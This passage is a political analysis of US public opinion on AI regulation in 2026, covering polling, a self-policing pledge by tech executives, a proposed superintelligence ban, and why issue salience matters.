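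In September 2026 Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about AI. By the end of the month he had met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which is close to the opposite of independent standards. Two thirds of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. The same share, and 54 percent of Republicans, said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence went much further than most voters wanted. It would also pause the most advanced development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

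A president can ignore 86 percent of the public if few of them will base their vote on the issue. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at a Connecticut school, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks still failed in the Senate. Fewer people opposed gun control, but senators expected them to remember the vote. The Argument's figures imply that about one voter in fifty both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. Those voters could decide a close race only if they would abandon their usual party over AI, and nobody has measured how many would.
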